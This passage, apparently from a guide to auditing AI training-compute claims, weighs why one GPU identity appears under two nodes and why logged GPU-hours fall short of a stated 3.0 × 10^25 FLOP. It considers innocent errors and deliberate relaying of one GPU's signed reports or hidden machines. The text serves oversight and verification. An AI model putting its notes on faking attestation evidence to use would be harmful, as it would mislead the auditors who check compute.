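| The operator renamed a server, and the log counted it under both names | All eight GPUs and the platform identifier are the same in both entries |
| A software error copied the wrong ueid into one entry | The signed reports contain two different device identity certificates |
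| Someone presented one GPU's reports as evidence for two nodes | Both reports are recent and have the same device certificate, but the switches listed in them fit only one node |

The first three causes are innocent, although the second would mean the developer had overstated the number of nodes. The last would be hard to explain as an accident.

The totals are also wrong. The developer states 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, which requires about 21.2 million GPU-hours. The intervals add up to only 16.9 million, enough for about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at that utilization. To reach the stated compute, the listed GPUs would have needed about 50% utilization, well above the 38 to 43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.

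The training steps can help explain the difference. If about 158,000 consecutive steps have no entries, the developer may have lost 11 days of the log. If every step is present and took the usual six seconds, but the manifest lists only about 1,630 active nodes on average, some machines are missing from the list. Their evidence may have failed to upload, or the developer may have wanted to hide them.

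There may also be no missing hours. The run could have used 8-bit arithmetic for about a quarter of the time, which would double the rated speed for that period. If so, the training settings should show the change, and the affected steps should be shorter. Or the developer's figure might include an earlier run that produced the starting weights, in which case the auditor would need a record for that run too.

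The developer could have caused both failures by accident while rebuilding a lost part of the log from backups, leaving out some intervals and copying an old report into another. The nightly timestamps would help because the auditor could compare the rebuilt log with copies from before the loss.

The auditor should refuse to confirm the device list and the compute figure until the developer supplies evidence for one of these explanations. A single duplicated GPU changes the total by less than 0.01%. But if someone relayed its reports deliberately, the collection software failed to collect them locally, and the auditor would have to doubt every node that used it.
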